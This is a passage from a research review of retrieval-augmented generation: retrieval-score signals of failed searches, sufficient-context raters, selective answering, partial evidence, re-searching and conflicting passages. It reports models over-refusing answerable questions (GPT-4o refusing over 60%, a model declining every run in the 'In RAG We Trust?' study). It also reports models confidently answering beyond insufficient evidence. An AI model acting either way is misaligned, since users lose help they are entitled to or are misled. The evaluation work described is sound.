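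With BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, the top score did slightly better on BEIR than any spread measure, which contradicts the paper's claim that every spread measure beats the top score in all settings. The gains on the reasoning questions are modest. An AUROC of 0.62 means that when a successful search is paired with a failed one, the failed search has the larger gap 38% of the time.

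A better retriever doesn't necessarily produce more informative scores. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), the retriever Diver ranked documents about twice as well as BM25 on BRIGHT (29.4 against 14.5 on a 100-point scale), but its top score predicted success slightly less well (0.58 against 0.60). Many of the paper's top-score results match those of Holdcroft and colleagues to the third decimal and probably come from the same runs, so it doesn't independently support their findings.

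One relevant document among 25 is a lenient definition of success, especially as a model may read only the first five. Counting only the top five changes the result little, and the gap's average AUROC on BRIGHT is then 0.63. More importantly, one relevant document may not be enough. In the news-article test by Banerjee and colleagues, most searches found at least one needed fact, but few found them all.

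### From a successful search to a correct answer

Holdcroft and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict correct answers. They gave Qwen3.6-27B the top five documents for each of 1,384 BRIGHT questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against the reference documents. They then simulated abstention by keeping only the questions with the highest top score or the largest gap. The paper's text describes 11 retrievers, but its detailed results and averages cover 14.

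| Coverage | Accuracy using the top score | Accuracy using the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The top score was almost useless for this purpose, while the gap raised accuracy by about 11 points at 10% coverage. But at that coverage, the system would decline 90 of every 100 questions, including about 56 it would have answered correctly.

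One retriever, Qwen2, accounts for a good part of the difference between the two measures. At 10% coverage, accuracy with this retriever was 39.1% on questions selected by top score and 76.8% on those selected by the gap. Without Qwen2, the gap's average advantage falls from 8.3 points to 6.0. The top score did better than the gap for BM25 and RaDeR, but results for individual retrievers are noisy because 10% coverage leaves only about 138 questions for each.

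Across all coverage levels, the average AUROC for predicting a correct answer was 0.51 with the top score and 0.57 with the gap. These results are weaker than those for retrieval, as expected. The model could misread a good document, and because the prompt told it to give its best answer and not refuse, it could also answer from parametric knowledge after a failed search. The gap did slightly worse when calculated over the five documents the model read (0.56) than over 25, so a system using the gap should retrieve more passages than it shows the model.

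### Questions that need two passages

To answer who was mayor when a bridge opened, a system needs one passage for the year and another for the mayor, and it often finds only one. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) studies such questions and counts a search as successful only if every needed passage is in the top five.

The main system in the study runs a dense search, uses the results to write further queries, and has a language model choose among the candidates. On MuSiQue, it missed at least one needed passage for 39.5% of the test questions. Bacellar fits a logistic regression that estimates the probability of success from nine features. Five describe the scores of the first search, three describe those of the follow-up searches, and the last is the number of words in the question. When the system kept only the half of the questions with the highest estimates,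 the failure rate fell to 20.6%. A single feature, the top score divided by the average of the top 50, provided most of this benefit, reducing the rate to 23.3%.

Bacellar calls this failure rate a "confident-wrong-answer rate", but the experiments don't measure answers. A model might still answer correctly with only one of the two passages, or fail to answer correctly with both.

Some of the predictability also comes from features other than retrieval scores. Question length was the most useful feature on MuSiQue, where long questions tend to need more steps. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, length alone did as well as all nine features together. A model trained on MuSiQue worked almost as well on 2WikiMultiHopQA as one trained on that dataset, which Bacellar takes as evidence that the features carry over between datasets. But length alone could explain this result, so it is weak evidence that the retrieval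 scores carry over.

Measures of how evenly scores are spread can also fail on multi-hop questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one such measure, applied to the first search's scores, barely beat random guessing. In many of the failures, the first search found one needed passage with a score well above the rest, but the follow-up search missed the other. The question about the mayor could produce list A if the top passage gave the year and no passage named the mayor.

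The evidence is mixed for Bacellar's claim that failures are harder to predict when the system uses dense search alone, which failed in 62.1% of the MuSiQue searches. Measured by average success rate over all levels of coverage, the nine features improved on random selection on MuSiQue by 0.19 with dense search alone and by 0.21 with the full system. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the improvement was larger with dense search alone (0.25 against 0.11), partly because the full system already succeeded on 85.5% of questions, which left less room for improvement.

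Choosing a threshold is a separate problem. Bacellar split the 1,000 MuSiQue questions in half 2,000 times, each time using one half to choose a threshold that kept the failure rate at or below 25%. On the other half, the failure rate exceeded 25% in 61% of the splits. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate meets the target, reduced that to 7%. But it also reduced the share of questions answered from 68% to 42%, and with a 20% target it usually found no acceptable threshold and declined every question.

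### When a flat list is good news

The scores in List B may also be close together because all five passages are excellent. If a town's archive contains five articles about the opening of the bridge, they should all score about the same, and the small gap would lead a system to decline a question it could easily answer. In the bridge example, both situation 1 (none of the five passages answers the question) and situation 3 (four of them give 1932) could produce a flat list.

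Researchers disagree on whether a high or low standard deviation in retrieval scores is a good sign. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) describes the usual view, that a high standard deviation shows the search has separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Chifu and colleagues describe the reverse, that a good query retrieves relevant documents with similar scores and a bad one retrieves a mixture. Their reading makes more sense for their collections, which averaged 60 to 179 relevant documents per query.

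Holdcroft and colleagues reply to a related worry, that the gap might work on reasoning questions only because those questions have few relevant documents. They report 4 to 5 relevant documents per question on BRIGHT, 2 to 4 on TEMPO and 1 to 5 on BEIR, so the reasoning questions aren't unusual among their benchmarks. But because the numbers are low on all three, the test doesn't cover a collection with dozens of good passages per question, such as a company archive full of near-identical versions of one policy.

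A longer list helps show whether the first few passages stand out from the background. If the fifth passage in list B scores 0.83 and the 25th scores 0.55, they do, but if the 25th scores 0.81, they don't. For the same reason, *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) calculates NQC over 100 documents, even though the systems it studies read far fewer. Even a longer list can't show this if there are more good passages than it can hold, because it may then contain no background passages for comparison.

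Another option is weighted information gain, which Chifu and colleagues describe as the average score of the top results minus the average over all the documents. If that overall average were 0.30 for both searches, list A would get 0.648 − 0.30 = 0.35 and list B would get 0.838 − 0.30 = 0.54. This measure ranks list B higher, while the score gap ranks list A higher. Ranking list B higher would be right if its five passages answered the question, but wrong if they were merely on the same subject. Telling which is the case requires checking whether the text contains enough for an answer, because the scores alone don't show this.

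### Why no score measure detects contradiction

Each retrieval score compares one passage with the question, and the search never compares the passages with one another. Suppose all five passages in list B give 1932, and then two of them change to 1937 while their scores stay the same. The passages now contradict one another, but the gap, the standard deviation, NQC and any other quantity calculated from the scores alone would be unchanged.

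If a real passage were rewritten to say the opposite, its retrieval score would change a little, but not in a way that reveals the conflict. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, used a language model to rewrite documents so that they supported the opposite of an original claim. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal became one saying that it often stays high. This produced about 63,000 pairs. One dense retriever scored the original above the rewritten version in 56% of the pairs tested, and another did so in 52%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The median difference between the two scores was 0.01.

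Some of the edits were incomplete. Two people checked a sample, and one found that 88% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, while the other put the figure at 58%. Incomplete edits would make the original and edited documents more alike, so they may explain part of the result.

BM25 scored the original higher in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those with the smallest edits. Since BM25 only counts words, this preference probably reflects query words that the edit removed or extra words that it added, not sensitivity to negation. A higher score for one passage doesn't indicate that the two contradict each other.

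The search can also hide a conflict by ranking one side lower. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they gave. It also measured how strongly the language model inside each retriever expected one answer over the other. The more strongly the model expected an answer, the more the sentence containing it tended to outscore the other in retrieval, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlations were weaker but still present, at 0.13 to 0.30, when the sentence with the expected answer stated the wrong relation, as if a passage saying the bridge was repaired in 1932 were competing with one saying it opened in 1937.

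These were short template sentences with one-token answers, and real passages contain much more that could affect the score. Still, if the retriever's model learned 1932 in training, passages that give 1937 may fall below the cut-off. The five retrieved passages would then agree, and comparing them would not reveal that others disagree.

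## Missing evidence: judging whether the passages contain an answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its code. One passage explains that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page. Another places room 404 at CERN. Both are relevant, but only the second is sufficient to answer the question.

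A system can also retrieve a sufficient passage and then cut the part that contains the answer. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) looked at HotpotQA questions for which the search had returned every needed paragraph. For 27% of them, the system removed the answer when it cut the text to fit its prompt. Its responses to those questions scored 0.20 for word overlap with the reference, compared with 0.61 when the answer stayed in the prompt. Systems should therefore check for sufficiency in the text that goes into the prompt, not in the search results.

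### What counts as sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) gives the usual definition. A question has sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to it given the information in all the passages together. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a deployed system can use it.

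Joren and colleagues add rules for three kinds of difficult case:

- **Multi-hop questions.** A reader may combine stated facts but not guess a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to say where Bob was born. It becomes enough if the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
- **Ambiguous questions.** The passages must both separate the possible meanings and answer the question. If one Mia from New York plays basketball and another from California plays volleyball, the context is sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?", because it covers either Mia.
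- **Ambiguous passages.** "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

### Whether contradictory passages are sufficient

The paper is inconsistent about contradictions. Its prose describes a context with contradictory information as insufficient, but its formal definition requires only that a plausible answer exist. Suppose three passages date the bridge's opening to 1932 and two date it to 1937. The context is insufficient according to the prose but sufficient under a literal reading of the definition, because both years are plausible answers.

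The rule for ambiguous passages closes part of the gap by requiring that a context with several plausible answers also show which question each one answers. This works if trains crossed the bridge from 1932 and cars from 1937. But if 1937 is a misprint, both years answer the same question, so there are no separate questions to tell apart.

Under this definition, a context can also be sufficient when its answer is false. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a system in use has no reference answer to check against. For example, the passage about room 404 is sufficient even though the story in it is a popular myth. The label "sufficient" therefore means only that the passages contain an answer, not that they agree or that the answer is true.

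### An automatic rater

To label cases in bulk, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. The model first lists the smaller questions it must answer to settle the main one, including any that involve hidden assumptions or arithmetic. It then answers them from the passages and outputs 1 if the passages are sufficient or 0 if they are insufficient. The prompt doesn't mention contradictions.

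They compared this rater with other methods on 115 hard cases that people had labelled. Precision is the share of a method's "sufficient" labels that were right, and recall is the share of sufficient cases that the method found.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | 87.8% | 0.85 | 0.94 | No |
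| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 0.89 | 0.87 | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6% | 0.94 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Looking for the reference answer in the text | 80.9% | 0.87 | 0.76 | Yes |

An accuracy of 93% on 115 cases means 8 errors, and with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

An entailment check needs a proposed answer and tests whether the passages support it. If they do, the context is sufficient. But context can also be sufficient without supporting the reference answer, which explains the low recall of TRUE-NLI. Suppose the reference answer is 1932 and the passages describe another bridge of the same name that opened in 1937. The passages don't entail 1932, but they offer a plausible answer, so they are sufficient by the definition. The entailment check would catch this mismatch, but the sufficiency rater might not.

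### How strong models behaved in 2024

Joren and colleagues used the rater to sort the questions in three sets by whether their context was sufficient: FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and the multi-hop sets MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, first with sufficient context, then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
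|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Adding passages also made them decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 10.2% covers all questions and the 66.1% only those with insufficient context, which are probably harder.

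Joren and colleagues found that the three stronger models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the insufficient cases. They think parametric knowledge explains most of this. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is often right. For others, the passages supply one fact and the rest comes from the model's parametric knowledge. The rater also makes mistakes.

A system that declined every question with insufficient context would lose these answers. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, so the figures in the table imply that GPT-4o answered about 71 of every 100 questions correctly. Declining all the insufficient cases would raise its selective accuracy to 83% but discard 34 of the 71 correct answers.

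The loss depends heavily on the questions, though. Among the 115 hand-labelled cases, models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of those with insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right in 9.6% of them and wrong in 40.4%, so abstaining on all of them would have prevented about four wrong answers for each correct one lost. And if users need to check an answer against its source, a correct answer that isn't in the passages may be of little use.

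A prompt can impose the same policy by accident. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that was told to answer only from the context and then given three true but off-topic passages. It declined in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, a condition that required a different instruction. For example, it correctly said that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but answered "Not enough information" when given the retrieved ones.

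### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues therefore treat sufficiency as one of two signals in a method they call selective generation:

1. The model rates its confidence. For open models, this is P(true), based on 20 sampled answers that the model judges five times. For commercial models, a single prompt asks for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities, and the system keeps the likelier one.
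2. FLAMe labels the context. Because it can't read long texts, the system cuts the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counts the whole as sufficient if any one chunk is.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the two signals into an estimate of whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system declines if the estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold, which its builders set according to how many questions they want answered and what a mistake would cost.

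Written as a chance of being right, the estimate is:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficient

Suppose a = −2, b = 3 and c = 1 (invented values), and "sufficient" is 1 or 0. An answer with confidence 0.9 and insufficient context gets z = 0.7, which is a 67% chance of being right. With confidence 0.6, the chance is 45% if the context is insufficient and 69% if it is sufficient. A threshold of 60% would accept the 0.9-confidence answer from memory and decline only the 0.6-confidence answer with insufficient context.

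Combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised selective accuracy by about 2 to 10 points over confidence alone. The largest gain, just over 10 points, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only a small share of the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got few answers right, its regression gave the sufficiency label zero weight.

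The chunking in step 2 probably limits the method. If one chunk gives 1932 and another gives 1937, each looks sufficient and the contradiction goes unnoticed. And if a multi-hop question needs facts from two chunks, neither looks sufficient alone. A rater that reads all the passages at once would avoid both problems but would need more compute.

Training the model itself to decline proved harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on data with "I don't know" as the answer to 20% of the questions. On MuSiQue, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to about 2%, even when all the "I don't know" examples had insufficient context.

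Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) got better results by training a model on the same question with different amounts of evidence, in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*. Each of their 2,400 training questions has four contexts: one with no support, one missing a needed fact, one with just enough evidence and one with extra material. Training pushes the log-probability of the answer below that of an abstention token for the first two contexts and above it for the other two.

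The resulting model, based on Qwen2.5-3B, abstained on 93% of the insufficient contexts and answered on 83% of the just-sufficient ones. A model trained only on sufficient contexts never abstained. Most of the benefit seems to come from including insufficient contexts in training, because a simpler method trained on the same four contexts did nearly as well. It switched from abstaining to answering at the right point for 78% of questions, compared with 81% for the first model. The simpler method was also steadier when the context contained extra material.

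### Sufficiency judgements in newer models

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including Claude 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took questions that strong models could answer and edited the question or its passages to introduce a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false assumption. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with a single document, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%.

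Models identified missing information more easily than any other flaw. This result may overstate their ability, since "missing information" was also their default label for other flaws and made up a quarter of all their responses on the single-document test. Some models also refused too readily. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered.

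More reasoning hasn't helped much. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 extra tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. In *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test on Korean law, models did well when they had every relevant provision and much worse when they had only some. With incomplete provisions, accuracy tended to fall further as reasoning effort rose, possibly because the models filled the gaps from parametric knowledge.

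Results for the newest models come from video question answering. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) includes 72 questions about first-person video for which the correct response is that the footage doesn't show enough. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in 3 of the 72, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none. Missing evidence may be harder to recognise in video than in text, so these scores don't carry over directly to RAG, but they give no reason to assume that better models have solved the problem. Similarly, in one shared competition on automated fact-checking, no system scored above 0.1 (out of 1) at identifying claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

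### Partial evidence

Passages that narrow down an answer without settling it seem more dangerous than passages with no useful information. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The reference answer for lovastatin is familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage may mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader category.

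The table shows how often models chose that option.

| Model | Passage names only the family | Passage names neither |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.3% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 75.0% |

These groups contain different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each question with and without its passage. In that comparison, naming the family lowered abstention by 13.8 points on average, though by only 1.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B. About half of the extra answers were wrong.

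An experiment on the same questions gives stronger evidence that the family name is the cause. Rayeed and colleagues took passages that named the exact disease and either replaced that name with the name of the disease's family or deleted the sentence containing it. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the passage gave the family name than when the sentence was deleted. All three models showed the effect.

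The obvious remedies did little. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72 on passages that named only the family, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 when the passage named the disease. Confidence is thus least informative on the passages where selective generation most depends on it. A 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate on the questions it answered than the 7-billion one. An instruction to decline when the passage gave only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those passages, but also by 9.1 points on passages that named the answer. A regression that gave confidence a different weight for each level of evidence might work better than one that only adds the two signals.

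The multiple-choice format makes the models look worse than they might in use, because it excludes the best response, "a form of hyperlipidemia". When Rayeed and colleagues let models answer freely, none gave the exact disease from such a passage, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family, which the passage supports. Likewise, if a passage gives only "the early 1930s" for the bridge's opening, a system can report that and add that it found no exact year. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) scores a partial answer as acceptable if it makes clear what is missing.

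Models also overlook missing information when they are given a usable substitute. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented facts to arithmetic problems that lacked a needed number. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that it couldn't work out the total because it had no financial information. When the question supplied an invented price of $3 instead, the model multiplied and answered $42. Across four open models, such usable facts made them 8 to 30 points less likely to point out the gap. Accepting a price that the user supplies is reasonable, as Madiraju acknowledges. Taking the year from a passage about a different bridge would be less reasonable, but the study didn't test retrieved passages.

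Missing evidence is easier to handle than false evidence. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Setiawan in which instructions to abstain worked when passages were missing but failed when they were misleading.

### Why silent passages don't show that no answer exists

If none of the five passages about the bridge gives a year, the collection may still contain one. Let p be the chance, before searching, that the collection holds the answer, and r the chance that the search returns it if it does. After a search that returns only silent passages:

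p(answer in collection) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, this gives 0.24 / 0.44, or 55%. The failed search lowers the chance from 80%, but the answer is still more likely than not to be there.

The same reasoning applies to questions whose answer could be "no". Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, ask whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is no if the phrase is absent from the complete index of the conference, but unknown if the search covered only the top 20 results or a complete index of the main track. To support a "no", the evidence must be complete for its scope, and that scope must include everything the question covers.

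Models often miss this distinction. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly concluded "no" in 37% of the cases with incomplete coverage, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Stating the rule in the prompt reduced these figures to 27%, 13% and 45%, but Claude Haiku then answered "unknown" more often when the evidence justified a "no".

The models did worst when the type of source implied that a list was incomplete but this wasn't stated in the text. Even with the rule in the prompt, they recognised at most 28% of these cases. Retrieved passages have the same problem, because a search returns only the best few matches and nothing in their text indicates what it left out. A designer can at least state in the prompt that the search left other passages out.

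### When to search again

In the calculation above, suppose a reworded query would find the answer 30% of the time if the collection holds it. The second search then has a 16% chance of success (0.55 × 0.3), and if it fails, the chance that the collection holds the answer falls only from 55% to 46%. A query that only slightly rewords the first will probably miss the same document for the same reason. Another search is most worthwhile when the system can make a more substantial change, such as using a different search method or looking for a different fact.

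A multi-hop question often indicates which facts are needed to answer it. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in. The first search may find that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. After each search, a small model judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model records what is missing, here Columbus's country of birth, and the system adds that to the next query. Without the judge, the share of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 43.3% to 27.5%. *MARA* (2026) uses a similar loop with a third label, "partially sufficient".

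The judge in S2G-RAG errs towards caution. It wrongly classified the evidence as sufficient in 6.4% of cases and as insufficient in 31.6%. Some of those insufficient verdicts may have been correct, because the test counted the evidence as complete once the search had found the right documents, even if the system had kept only some of their sentences.

More searching brings diminishing returns and some harm. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, studied Search-R1, a system that decides for itself when to search. Answering after a fixed number of searches gave the following accuracy on 200 questions:

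| Searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

When left to decide whether to keep searching, the system made 27.3% of its searches after it could already have answered correctly. On 10 of the 200 questions, it could have given the right answer earlier but ended with a wrong one. Some of the early answers may have come from the model's memory, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence was sufficient at that point.

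Luo then trained a judge to stop the search early. On 800 other questions, it cut searches by 3.7% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. It stopped early on 69 questions, and on 27 of them the system couldn't yet answer correctly or wouldn't have searched again anyway. In validation, 91% of the judge's decisions to stop had been right, but it had made only 11, and the share fell to 62% in the final test.

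Other systems make the choice differently. Self-RAG, an early example described by Tang and colleagues, trains the model to produce special tokens that trigger a search and grade the results. *Stop-RAG* (2025) estimates the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, then picks the option with the higher value. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has the system abstain if, once the allowed searches run out, key parts of the question still lack support, most new passages don't help, and successive searches leave the same gaps. *Partial Evidence Bench* covers cases where the full collection holds the answer but the system lacks permission to read the documents it needs. Searching again can't help in these cases, so the system should report what it can't access.

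## Conflicting passages: how models respond when they read them together

Several passages can each give a clear answer but disagree with one another, which leaves the system without a clear answer. Most systems rely on the language model to detect and handle the disagreement while generating its response. The right way to handle it depends on why the passages disagree.

### Why passages disagree

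*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts conflicts by cause and describes how a good answer should handle each. The table adapts this scheme. Its examples come from the paper's Google searches, except the example of the two Michael Jordans, which comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025).

| Cause | Example | What a good answer does |
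|---|---|---|
| Two things share a name | Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963, Michael Jordan the professor in 1956 | Gives both years and says whose they are |
| Some passages are out of date | Passages put the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38 | Gives the latest figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones |
| A passage is wrong | Season 5 of *Prison Break* began on 4 April 2017, but one passage says 30 May | Gives 4 April and leaves the other date out |
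| The sources really disagree | Some sources recommend fasting for people with diabetes and others advise against it | Reports both sides without picking one |

Cattan and colleagues' category of "complementary information" includes shared names as well as vague questions such as "Who has the biggest airport?" King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia is the biggest by area, while Atlanta's airport has the most passengers. One person could accept both answers, so presenting them as a debate is a mistake.

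The cause of a conflict isn't always obvious from the text. The wrong date for *Prison Break* is the day the season ended, a real date with the wrong label. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", the search-result snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these years belonged to different events in the company's history. A system that read only the snippets could easily mistake the different years for an error or a dispute.

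No single policy works for all four causes of conflict. Listing every answer works when a question could refer to either Michael Jordan, but it also presents a misprint as equal to the correct answer. Giving only the best-supported answer removes the misprint, but it also leaves out the professor and one side of the diabetes debate.

### When the passages contradict the model's memory

Passages can also agree with one another but contradict the model's parametric knowledge. If all five passages give 1937 as the year the bridge opened but the model learned 1932, comparing the passages won't reveal this conflict.

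Most methods for this problem decide in advance whether to trust the passages or start from the model's memory. Starting from memory protects against bad passages but loses what good ones add. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares these methods on a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the supplied facts, which can be right, wrong, a mix of both, or missing. Each method did well with either right facts or wrong ones, but not both.

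The gap between a model's predictions with and without the supplied facts grew when the facts were wrong, but its size didn't show whether to trust the facts or the model's memory. Relying on memory by default isn't safe either, because models recall popular subjects well and obscure ones badly.

In practice, the two kinds of conflict overlap. A model given three passages that date an event to 1932 and two that date it to 1937 may also have learned one of those years in training, which then acts like an extra, unseen passage. Benchmarks built on public facts therefore test what a model has memorized as well as how it uses the passages.

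### How often search results conflict

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often ordinary questions produce conflicting search results. They took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. A crowd worker read the snippets and noted the answer each one gave. About 25% of the questions had at least two different answers. For the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, for example, the results gave June 2003, July 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

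Counting how many results support each answer would often fail to settle these conflicts. Questions with conflicting results had 2.47 different answers on average, and at least half of the results supported the same answer for only 29% of these questions.

The 25% is a rough figure. Only one worker labelled each question, and when a researcher relabelled 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The definition also counts any two different answers as a conflict, even if both could be true. And since the workers saw snippets, some of the conflicts may disappear on the full page, as the Toyota one does.

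On the other hand, choosing unambiguous questions should make conflict rarer than in everyday use. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports conflicts for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which also supplied the unambiguous ones. How a question is worded may matter as much as the quality of the sources.

There is less evidence on how often each cause occurs. Annotators for Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 searches and found no conflict in 161, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research findings in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these rates may not hold for ordinary searches. Misinformation was rare even in this sample, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

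Benchmarks have the opposite balance. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) explains that natural examples are hard to collect, so researchers often create conflicts by planting false statements in real text. A model's score on such a benchmark mostly measures how it handles false statements, the least common cause of conflict in the annotated searches. This is useful for a system whose documents an attacker could edit, but it gives little idea of how the system would handle two honest sources from different years.

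### How models handle the disagreement

Models answer less accurately when passages conflict, even when the passages are real search results. On the questions that Liu, Ning and colleagues collected, GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the reference answer 54% of the time when the results agreed and 43% of the time when they conflicted. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 53% to 36%, and Phi-3-medium from 52% to 43%. Some of the difference may arise because questions with conflicting results are harder anyway.

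Simple instructions didn't help much. Crowd workers most often justified their choice by citing the majority of the results, but telling the models to take a majority vote changed their accuracy on the conflicting questions by only about two points, up for two models and down for GPT-4o-mini. Giving GPT-4o-mini only results from trusted sites slightly lowered its score.

Measuring accuracy is also not enough, because an answer can contain the right fact and still misrepresent the evidence. Cattan and colleagues tested several models with an ordinary prompt. When a question had a single right answer, the models included it 87% to 92% of the time, but they handled the conflict in the way its cause required in only 59% to 68% of all cases. Genuine disputes were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, handled 36.2% of them correctly and otherwise tended to give one side or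 lean heavily towards it. When there was no conflict, or when some passages were merely out of date, it made the opposite mistake of hedging over answers it should have stated plainly.

Telling the model the true cause of the conflict raised its score on disputes to 87.9%, so it could write a balanced answer once it knew one was needed. Asking it to identify the cause itself before answering raised the score to 73.3%. The best model named the right category for 65.3% of the searches, while always choosing "no conflict" would have been right for 35%. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) studies this classification problem using the same categories.

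Wang and colleagues combined several causes in one benchmark, RAMDocs. Each of its 500 questions has one to three right answers, and the documents for a question can include up to two that give a false answer and up to two that are irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it gives every right answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B did this for 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B for 20.6%.

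Two further tests with Llama separated the reasons for failure. In the first, every document was true, but one right answer was supported by a single document and the other by up to three. The score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model tended to drop the less common answer. In the second, each of two right answers had one document, and adding up to three documents that supported a false answer reduced the score by 46%. This second result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a system without outside knowledge would have little reason to reject a false answer when three documents support it, only one supports each right answer, and the editing was meant to leave no trace.

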